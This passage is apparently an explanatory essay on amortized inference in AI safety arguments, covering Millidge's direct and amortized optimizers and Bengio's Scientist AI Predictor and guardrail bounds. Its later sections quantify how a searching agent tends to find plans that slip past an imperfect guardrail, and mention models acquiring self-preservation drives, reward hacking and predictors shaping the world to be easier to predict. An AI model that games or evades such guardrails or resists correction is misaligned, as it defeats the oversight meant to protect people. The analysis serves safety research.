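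| Twice the capacity, not retrained on the new mix | 1 in 10 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.055 |
| Original size, retrained on the new mix | 1 in 10 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.016 |

The average error rises elevenfold without any change to the network. Doubling the network's capacity beforehand helps less than retraining it afterwards. Retraining also slightly increases the error on common questions, because the network devotes less of its capacity to them.

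The official networks of the Go program KataGo start to play nonsensically on boards more than 30 points wide, which they didn't train on. A volunteer spent months retraining one on large boards, and the new version almost always beats the official networks there. Another network, retrained only on the small 9 × 9 board, is one of the strongest at that size, but KataGo's developers warn that it will have lost the ability to evaluate positions on other sizes.

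Retraining works well if the mix of questions changes slowly and someone notices. If the mix changes faster than the system can learn, its quick answers are always somewhat out of date. Very capable systems might cause such changes, for example by inventing technologies that raise new questions or by leading rivals to change their tactics. But they might also learn faster or practise on simulated cases before the real ones arrive. It is an open question which effect is larger, and the Go experiments provide little evidence because the rules of Go never changed.

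### Random, systematic and self-serving errors

Errors that persist may be random or systematic. Random errors vary between copies of a system and have no consistent direction, so averaging removes them. Systematic errors go in the same direction whenever the same kind of case comes up, and some also favour someone's interests, such as those of the system's owner.

The table shows how these errors might look if four copies of a network estimated the probability that a grinding pump has a worn bearing. The actual probability is 64%. There are two repair shops, one that earns more from replacing bearings and one that earns more from replacing filters.

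| Kind of error | Estimates in the shop that profits from bearings | Estimates in the shop that profits from filters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54%, 71%, 68%, 63% | 70%, 57%, 66%, 63% |
| Systematic | 75%, 77%, 76%, 76% | 76%, 75%, 77%, 76% |
| Favours the shop | 75%, 77%, 76%, 76% | 52%, 51%, 53%, 52% |

The last two rows are indistinguishable in the shop that profits from bearings, and the difference appears only when the interest changes and everything else stays the same.

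Amortization mainly explains systematic error on rare or unimportant cases. It also explains some random error, because separately trained networks end up with different weights. It gives no reason to expect errors to favour anyone, since their size depends on how often a case occurs, how much it affects the loss and how much capacity the network has. KataGo's blind spot, for example, made it lose games.

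An amortized system can still make self-serving errors if its training rewards them. If a repair shop trained its network to maximize repair income, the network would learn to exaggerate the probability of a worn bearing. The bias would come from the training objective, and amortization would only let the network produce the biased estimate quickly. More capacity would reduce errors caused by too little capacity, but it would help the network learn this exaggeration more precisely.

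## Amortized inference in arguments about AI safety

Two arguments about AI safety depend on how amortized systems fail. AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that systems that generalize from past solutions are probably safer than systems that search for the best solution to each new problem. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system whose inference network estimates how likely an action is to cause harm. Both expect more computation to bring a network closer to a posterior, so errors that persist despite extra computation, like the blind spot of the Go program KataGo, are a problem for both arguments.

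### Direct and amortized optimizers

Millidge distinguished direct from amortized optimization in 2022, while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. A direct optimizer searches for the best answer to each situation as it arises. An amortized optimizer learns a function from past situations and their solutions, then uses it to compute new answers. Direct and amortized inference are the special cases in which the answer is a posterior.

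Developers use both direct and amortized methods to get better answers from language models. Suppose a second network scores each answer, and one answer in 100 scores well enough to pass. With the direct method, the developer generates answers to a question until one passes, which takes 100 attempts on average. With the amortized method, the developer trains the language model on these scores until most of its first attempts pass.

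Millidge claims that amortized systems stay near their training data. A chess program that searches can play arbitrarily well with only the rules and a lot of computation, and it can find moves unlike any it has played before, whereas an amortized program has to learn from millions of games. Millidge also doubts that neural networks can generalize accurately to cases arbitrarily far from their training data, so he considers sudden jumps in ability less likely in amortized systems.

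More computation brings a direct optimizer closer to the best possible answer, but it brings an amortized optimizer closer to the posterior over solutions implied by its training data. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. The training data contain no such book, so a better model would only imitate more accurately what today's writers imagine it would contain.

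If the posterior assigns almost no probability to dangerous behaviour, a closer approximation to it is safer. The main danger is then that the network misgeneralizes and assigns dangerous behaviour more probability than the posterior does. For example, a small network might assign a probability of one in 10,000 to a dangerous response whose posterior probability is one in a million. Better training would reduce this difference.

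### Objections to the distinction

Critics replied that we can describe almost any system as modelling a distribution. A network that accurately learned the distribution of a perfect chess program's moves would only be modelling data, but it would beat every human player. Similarly, a network trained on a harmful planner's decisions would make harmful decisions. Millidge's conclusion requires training data whose posterior makes dangerous behaviour improbable, so the critics say he has only moved the safety problem into the choice of data.

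A trained network may also learn to search internally, if searching is the best way to reproduce the solutions in its training data. Millidge accepts this possibility but thinks current architectures make it difficult, because one pass through a network has a fixed number of steps and can't branch as a tree search does. Critics answered that nobody knows what a large network can compute in one pass. They disagreed about whether language models that imitate goal-directed people already search, because learned habits could produce the same behaviour.

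Developers can also build a search on top of an amortized network, as KataGo's developers did. Millidge expected advanced systems to combine both methods and rely mostly on amortization. But even a simple search can take a system far from its network's usual behaviour. Suppose a search samples 3,000 plans from the network for each decision and chooses the one it rates highest. If the network gives the search's favourite plan a probability of only 0.1%, the system will still choose that plan in 95% of decisions.

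Millidge also suggested that engineers could predict how amortized systems behave in unfamiliar situations from scaling laws, which describe how a network's error falls as its size and training data grow. One critic pointed out that scaling laws measure error on familiar data and nobody can list all the unfamiliar cases. Results for prior-data fitted networks support this doubt, because a small share of inputs accounted for most of the error even when the average error was tiny.

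### What reasoning models have changed

Developers now train many language models with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On problems with computer-checkable answers, the model writes many long solutions, and training reinforces those that reach the correct answer. The reward depends on whether a solution works, not on whether a person would have written it, so this training changes what the network amortizes and no longer approximates the posterior over human text.

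Extra computation therefore improves the fit to a fixed dataset and also allows more attempts, the successful ones becoming new training data. One of Millidge's critics had made this point about reinforcement learning in general. If the attempts include a method that nobody has published, the network can learn to use it, so the argument about the textbook from 2100 doesn't apply.

Reasoning models can also search across many passes, trying an approach, checking it and starting again. Millidge had already described step-by-step reasoning in language models as a basic form of direct optimization. Some models go further and run code, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it wrote a sampling program to calculate a posterior.

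Each step of the reasoning still comes from an amortized network, and o1-preview was still less accurate when the correct answer was improbable text, so misgeneralization remains a danger. A system that searches could also find a solution that earns the reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Staying near the training data is less reassuring when the model produced much of that data itself.

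### How the Scientist AI would learn

In a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that both stages of current training worry him, because imitating human text can give models human drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning can give them goals that nobody chose. He proposes an alternative called the Scientist AI, which would estimate probabilities without goals of its own. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, in June 2025 he launched the nonprofit LawZero to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

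*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses these theories to answer questions. The world model holds a distribution over theories of how the world works, whereas a robot's world model tracks the state of one environment. The ideal answer to a question is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages over all the theories.

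Averaging over every theory for every question would take too much computation, so the inference machine amortizes the averaging. Bengio's *AI Scientists* describes an earlier version of the idea, in which one network generates theories and a second learns to answer questions using only the first as its teacher.

Averaging over theories matters because several can fit the same data. Suppose two theories fit equally well, and an action has no chance of causing harm under one and a 20% chance under the other. The average probability of harm is 10%, but a network that had learned only the first theory would put it at zero.

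The latest version of the plan comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It combines a Predictor, which gives the probability that a statement is true, with an Explainer, which suggests possible causes. Training would work like this:

1. A program converts the raw data into statements that are known to be true. A claim in a document becomes a record that a particular person made that claim. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs count as facts about the world.
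2. For each statement, the Explainer suggests explanations in ordinary language. If someone made a claim, the explanations must include the possibility that the claim is true.
3. The Predictor gives probabilities to these explanations and uses them to predict the statement.
4. Training lowers an objective whose only minimum is the posterior given the data.

If many people write that the Earth is flat, the Predictor should conclude that they share a false belief, because this explains their writing and fits the physical measurements. A language model trained only to predict text does not separate what people say from what is true in this way. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that this separation should stop the Predictor from imitating harmful behaviour described in its training text.

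Training also never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, a condition that LawZero calls consequence invariance. Bengio explained in the interview that a predictor rewarded for accurate forecasts in the future could benefit from making the world easier to predict.

The finished Predictor can answer in a single pass or average over causes that the Explainer suggests. For the grinding pump, the Explainer might suggest a worn bearing, to which the Predictor would assign a probability of 64%. Averaging over the two possible faults would then give the earlier forecast of a 42% chance of seizing. The Explainer is also amortized, so it might miss a cause that matters.

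### Convergence to the correct probabilities

In *AI Scientists*, Bengio wrote that larger networks trained for longer are guaranteed to converge to the Bayesian answers. The 2025 paper says that the training objective has a single best solution, and that more computation makes training more likely to get close to it. But having a single best solution doesn't ensure that a real network can represent it or that training will find it.

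The 2026 paper treats convergence as an assumption. As training continues, the share of questions on which the Predictor differs noticeably from the posterior is assumed to shrink to zero. This share is measured over the questions that users actually ask. Bengio and colleagues then prove that confident mistakes become rare. For a chosen number r, they count a mistake whenever either of these is true:

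- The Predictor gives less than r/2, but the posterior probability is more than r.
- The Predictor gives more than 1 − r/2, but the posterior probability is less than 1 − r.

In both cases, the Predictor is wrong by more than r/2. If errors of that size become rare, the confident mistakes must become rare too. With r = 2%, an estimate of 0.9% for a harm with a posterior probability of 5% would be such a mistake.

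This result concerns the share of questions, so the Predictor could still be badly wrong about any particular one. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said that we can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, and that it may withhold knowledge but won't lie. If the assumption holds, the theorem supports that trust for most questions when training is finite.

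### Bounds on the risk of an action

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposed checking each action by searching for a plausible theory under which it causes harm. A theory's contribution to the risk is its posterior weight times the probability of harm it predicts. The system rejects the action if any theory's contribution exceeds a threshold.

This limits the real risk. If the true theory has posterior weight w and predicts harm with probability p, its contribution is w × p. An action passes only if this is at most the threshold, so

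p ≤ threshold / w

The table shows an action that passes with a threshold of 0.1%.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| B | 4.9% | 1% | 0.049% |
| C | 0.1% | 90% | 0.090% |

If theory A is true, the bound on the risk is 0.105%, which is close to the actual 0.1%. If C is true, the bound is 100%, which is no help, and the action will probably cause harm. Lowering the threshold to 0.001% would guarantee a risk of at most 1% even under C, but it would also rule out many actions that are almost certainly safe.

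The true theory's weight, w, is unlikely to fall far below its starting value. Suppose the next observation has probability t under the true theory and m under the weighted average of all the theories. Bayes' rule multiplies w by t/m, so it multiplies 1/w by m/t. If the true theory generates the data, the average of m/t over possible observations is at most 1, so 1/w doesn't increase on average. A positive quantity that doesn't increase on average has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, so w has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its starting value.

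However, the prior weight may be tiny. In Bengio's proposal, it halves with every extra bit needed to describe a theory, so a theory that takes 20 bits more than its rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight. The argument also fails if the prior excludes the true theory.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

The 2026 paper bounds a different probability, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The system's guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would increase the risk of harm too much. A dangerous Predictor is one that would cause serious harm despite this guardrail, by underestimating the harm on many related questions.

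Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when networks have random weights, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. After training, the dangerous share of each group is at most C × R, so

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The argument is that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors.

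The bound holds at every stage of training, so it doesn't require the Predictor to be close to the posterior. But Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and many amortization errors are of this kind.

Amortization errors may also be coordinated without any hidden goal. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the guardrail wrongly approves 20 steps, and each wrong approval has a 1% chance. The chance of all 20 is 10^−40 if the mistakes are independent, but 1% if they all depend on one misjudgement. An amortized network uses the same weights for every question, so mistakes on related questions tend to occur together. The Go program KataGo was never rewarded in training for losing rings of stones, but its network still learned to misjudge them. A tendency like this would make C larger in the bound.

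### What can go wrong with finite computation

As in the earlier pump bearing example, a Predictor can underestimate a rare risk with almost no effect on its average loss. For example, it might give a 0.001% probability of harm when the posterior probability is 0.1%.

Bengio and colleagues reply that approximation errors appear as higher loss or greater uncertainty, and that developers can respond by adding safety margins or withholding answers. In this example, the higher loss would be very hard to notice, and a safety margin could be too small. If developers multiplied every risk estimate by ten and blocked actions whose adjusted risk was above 0.05%, they would raise this estimate to 0.01% and still approve the action.

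As the earlier example of overestimated plans showed, a search over many plans tends to find a network's mistakes, including a guardrail's. Suppose an agent considers 10,000 plans for a task, 100 of them harmful, and the guardrail has an independent 1% chance of missing each harmful plan. If the harmful plans are also the most effective, and the agent chooses the most effective plan that passes, it will choose a harmful one 63% of the time.

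Bengio accepts that an agent trained to defeat an imperfect guardrail will always find a way past it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested that the system could estimate a confidence interval around each probability and reject questions on which its answer is unreliable. He also suggested training the agent and the guardrail together as one network, so that the agent doesn't learn to favour plans about which the guardrail is uncertain.

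These measures would reduce the risk if the system could recognize its errors. If the confidence intervals exposed 90% of the guardrail's misses, the agent in the example would choose a harmful plan about 10% of the time instead of 63%. The remaining misses would be confident mistakes, which neither measure addresses. Bengio said his mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the uncertainty estimates, which only improve the chances. The guarantee covers harmful goals so difficult that a randomly initialized network would almost never achieve them.

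The search for harmful theories can also fail. If the network gives theory C almost no weight, the search will almost always miss it, and the total risk in the table falls from 0.234% to 0.144%. Bengio considers such missing theories the most serious kind of error. Including an incorrect theory only makes the system too cautious, and small errors in the weights can be estimated and allowed for. But sampling from the network doesn't reveal a missing theory, because the network almost never produces it. The reweighting example with two faulty parts failed for the same reason.

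Bengio proposes a separate, more exploratory network to generate theories that the first one misses. He also wants the system to consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that people have missed too. At run time, the system could use more computation on difficult cases, as AlphaGo did when it searched ahead from its network's suggestions. But KataGo's failures show that a search guided by the same network can fail to catch the network's errors.

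Using one network for both the agent and the guardrail has a related advantage. If the network lacks a theory, the agent can't use that theory to plan harm. But the agent could still choose a harmful plan for other reasons, and the guardrail wouldn't block it.

### The state of the research programme

LawZero announced a formal safety argument in July 2026. Its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that, under clearly stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small. The paper specifies what the conversion of raw data must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method for doing it. It also leaves the size of errors from limited computation to future work.

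In the interview, before the paper's release, Bengio described a first system that might not satisfy all the mathematical conditions but could serve as a guardrail for existing AI agents. A guardrail as large as the agent it checks would roughly double the computation, though he thinks a specialized one could be smaller. He also hopes to develop an agent with similar guarantees. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them.

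The guarantees require training a new model from scratch, which is expensive. Bengio therefore wants to start by fine-tuning existing models and showing that they become more honest without losing capability. This would test the idea, but the mathematical results wouldn't apply to those models. He said that LawZero would need more computing power and engineers, and that a full-scale agent would need funding from companies, governments or philanthropists.

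### How small the error has to be

The arguments make different demands on the amortization error, as the table shows.

| Argument | What the error must be | Cases that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Millidge's claim that more computation makes amortized systems safer | Small on average | Cases similar to the training data |
| Bengio's claim that confident mistakes become rare | Small on nearly all questions | Questions that users actually ask |
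| A guardrail checking an agent that searches | Small in the worst case | Every plan the agent might find |
| Rejecting uncertain answers | Known in size | Every question, including unfamiliar ones |
| The 2026 bound on dangerous Predictors | Not coordinated across related questions | Questions whose answers together allow serious harm |

Millidge's claim depends on low average error, which training is best at providing because it reduces that error directly. But a system that searches or changes its environment may soon face cases unlike its training data. Bengio's claim about confident mistakes has the same problem if an agent asks the questions, because it may ask mostly about plans that the Predictor misjudges.

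A guardrail could tolerate large errors in its risk estimates if it had reliable bounds on them. Suppose it estimates a risk of 0.1%, with reliable bounds of 0.01% and 5% on the exact posterior. Developers who accept risks up to 1% can reject the action because the upper bound exceeds their limit. The system would reject some safe actions but would not approve one whose posterior risk was above 1%.

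It is hard to put a reliable limit on how often a guardrail misses rare harms. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one harmful plan in 1,000, developers would need to test it on about 3,000 independent harmful plans without a miss. The result would apply only to plans like those in the test. An agent that searches for effective plans could find a different kind, for which the guardrail's miss rate would be unknown.
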